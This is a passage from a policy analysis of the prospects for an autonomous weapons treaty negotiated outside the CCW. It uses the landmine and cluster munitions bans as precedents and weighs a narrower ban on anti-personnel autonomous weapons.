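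Both processes also needed a government willing to lead. Canada and Norway each committed to leading within months of the CCW's failure, but neither Løvold nor AFP reports any government making that commitment in November 2026. Austria, Ireland and Mexico are obvious candidates because they belonged to both earlier core groups and were among the seven states behind the most ambitious plan in Geneva. Brazil, which has spoken for the largest group of supporters, never joined the cluster munitions treaty and may be more reluctant to leave the CCW.

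### What the treaties achieved

The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Even so, by 2022 the landmine treaty had led to the destruction of more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, according to Human Rights Watch. States had cleared hundreds of square kilometres of land, and the number of new victims each year had fallen considerably.

Members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stockpiles, which had contained 178 million small bombs. There were no reports of a member using the weapons after the treaty's adoption. Human Rights Watch campaigned for both treaties, but this evidence is mostly counts of physical objects, which are easier to check than claims about changed attitudes. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that states were still working on the cluster munitions treaty at a meeting in Laos this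 autumn.

An autonomous weapons treaty would be harder to verify than a mine ban. An army can blow up a mine in front of witnesses, but a software update could restore a drone's ability to choose targets after the army has removed it.

### The case against going without the main developers

One objection to negotiating elsewhere is that the treaty would not bind the states whose weapons cause the most concern. Russia would have even less reason to join a treaty written without it.

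Human Rights Watch argues that states with something to lose do take part in negotiations held elsewhere. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions joined the Oslo talks, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. It also argues that the absence of the great powers allows a stronger text. That was true of the nuclear ban, which is absolute, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

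Many advanced armies thought they could do without landmines, which were an old technology, whereas the military value of autonomous drones is still rising. In that respect autonomous weapons are more like nuclear weapons. But they are closer to mines in that dozens of countries can buy or build them. So a promise by Austria or Mexico not to use certain autonomous drones would restrain either country more than a promise not to make a nuclear bomb, which neither was planning to do.

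The landmine and cluster munitions treaties have also lost members. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine could not do the same, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, a step the treaty does not provide for.

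Five departures are few for a treaty with more than 160 members, and Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in both treaties. But the states that left were among those with the most reason to fear an invasion. Governments considering an autonomous weapons treaty would face the same pressure from the start, because Russia already uses drones that appear to find their own targets.

Tegmark answered this kind of pessimism by saying that disarmament has succeeded "even during times of deep geopolitical adversity". States did agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and a ban on biological weapons in 1972, during the Cold War, but the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted those treaties. The landmine and cluster munitions bans went ahead without the United States and Russia, but they were agreed in calmer years. None of these examples shows that states can make an effective treaty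 without the great powers during a major war in Europe.

### Can a treaty influence states that stay out?

Supporters argue that a treaty can also influence states that do not join it, by making a weapon disreputable, deterring investors and changing what armies buy. Some evidence supports this, though the influence has often been temporary.

In the 25 years after the landmine treaty, campaigners' monitors recorded only one American use of anti-personnel mines, in Afghanistan in 2002. A few weeks after the Dublin conference in 2008, the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than one percent of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped that deadline in 2017. The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in November 2024 it agreed to supply anti-personnel mines too.

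The effect on companies seems to have lasted longer. Belgium banned investment in makers of cluster munitions in 2007. Norway's state pension fund excluded Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, for producing them, and Singapore's ST Engineering for producing landmines. ST Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer made either weapon, and Textron announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster munitions, although neither Singapore nor the United States had joined the treaty. Investors were probably only part of the reason, since Textron cited falling orders and difficulty getting exports approved.

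Procurement could matter more for autonomous weapons. If several large European armies bought only drones with built-in limits on where and how long they can operate, manufacturers might find it cheaper to include those limits in every model. Before the conference, the ICRC argued that binding rules would help developers avoid costly redesigns and promote shared international standards. This is plausible for a company that sells to many allied governments, but much less so for a Russian factory with one customer. A boycott of suppliers would also be difficult when the essential part is an ordinary minicomputer.

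An outside treaty would probably influence undecided American allies most. Britain and Japan joined both the landmine and cluster munitions treaties without the United States, although EU diplomats counted the two countries among the governments resisting binding rules in November. If Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined, a treaty could change much of the arms market. Without them, it might end up more like the nuclear ban, with many members but few that had planned to acquire the weapons.

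Supporters would probably be wise to prepare an outside process now, without leaving the CCW. If they launched one in early 2027 and it took as long as the cluster munitions talks, they would have a treaty by the middle of 2028, probably before the CCW's parties considered the experts' report. The United States and Russia would then have to choose between negotiating a protocol and watching others adopt a treaty they could not influence. If supporters waited for the CCW to fail at the end of 2028, the same process would last into 2030.

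### A ban on weapons that target people

Supporters could also seek a narrower, separate treaty that bans only anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those that target people. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, argued for a specific prohibition on these weapons. The blog accepts posts from outside writers, so this one may not represent the ICRC's position. The ICRC does want this ban, but as part of a broader protocol.

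The landmine treaty is also a useful precedent because it bans only anti-personnel mines and leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC (2026) notes that some of the most effective bans came before a weapon was widely used, citing blinding lasers and the exploding bullets that states renounced in St Petersburg in 1868. Russia proposed the 1868 ban, although its own army had developed such a bullet.

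The humanitarian case rests partly on protecting fighters whom soldiers must spare, such as the wounded. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) warned that anti-personnel systems could violate the rule against denying quarter, that is, refusing to take prisoners. Owuamanam wrote in an August blog post that automated force would do the most harm to those least able to build or resist it.

A narrow ban would avoid much of the argument about how much human control is "meaningful". Armies could keep missile defences and drones that hunt radars or tanks, which might make the ban acceptable to governments that would never agree to the campaigners' full list.

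But it would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, which was apparently looking for propane tanks. The boundary would also be hard to enforce, as it is with mines. Governments still disagree about whether the landmine treaty covers anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off. A drone trained to attack motorcycles would raise the same question.

The military objection may be harder to overcome. Finland and Poland wanted mines back because mines can slow an invading army even where few soldiers guard the border. Drones that attack infantry without an operator could do the same, so frontline states might resist this ban more than limits on other autonomous weapons.

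Even so, a narrow ban suits an outside process better than the full two-tier treaty does. It could be short, and governments could decide fairly quickly whether they accepted the principle. Detailed limits on duration, area and testing need advice from the armies that use the weapons, which is a good reason to keep working on those limits in the CCW. But if the ban on targeting people were negotiated elsewhere, the United States and Russia might find it easier to keep prohibitions out of the 2028 instrument altogether.
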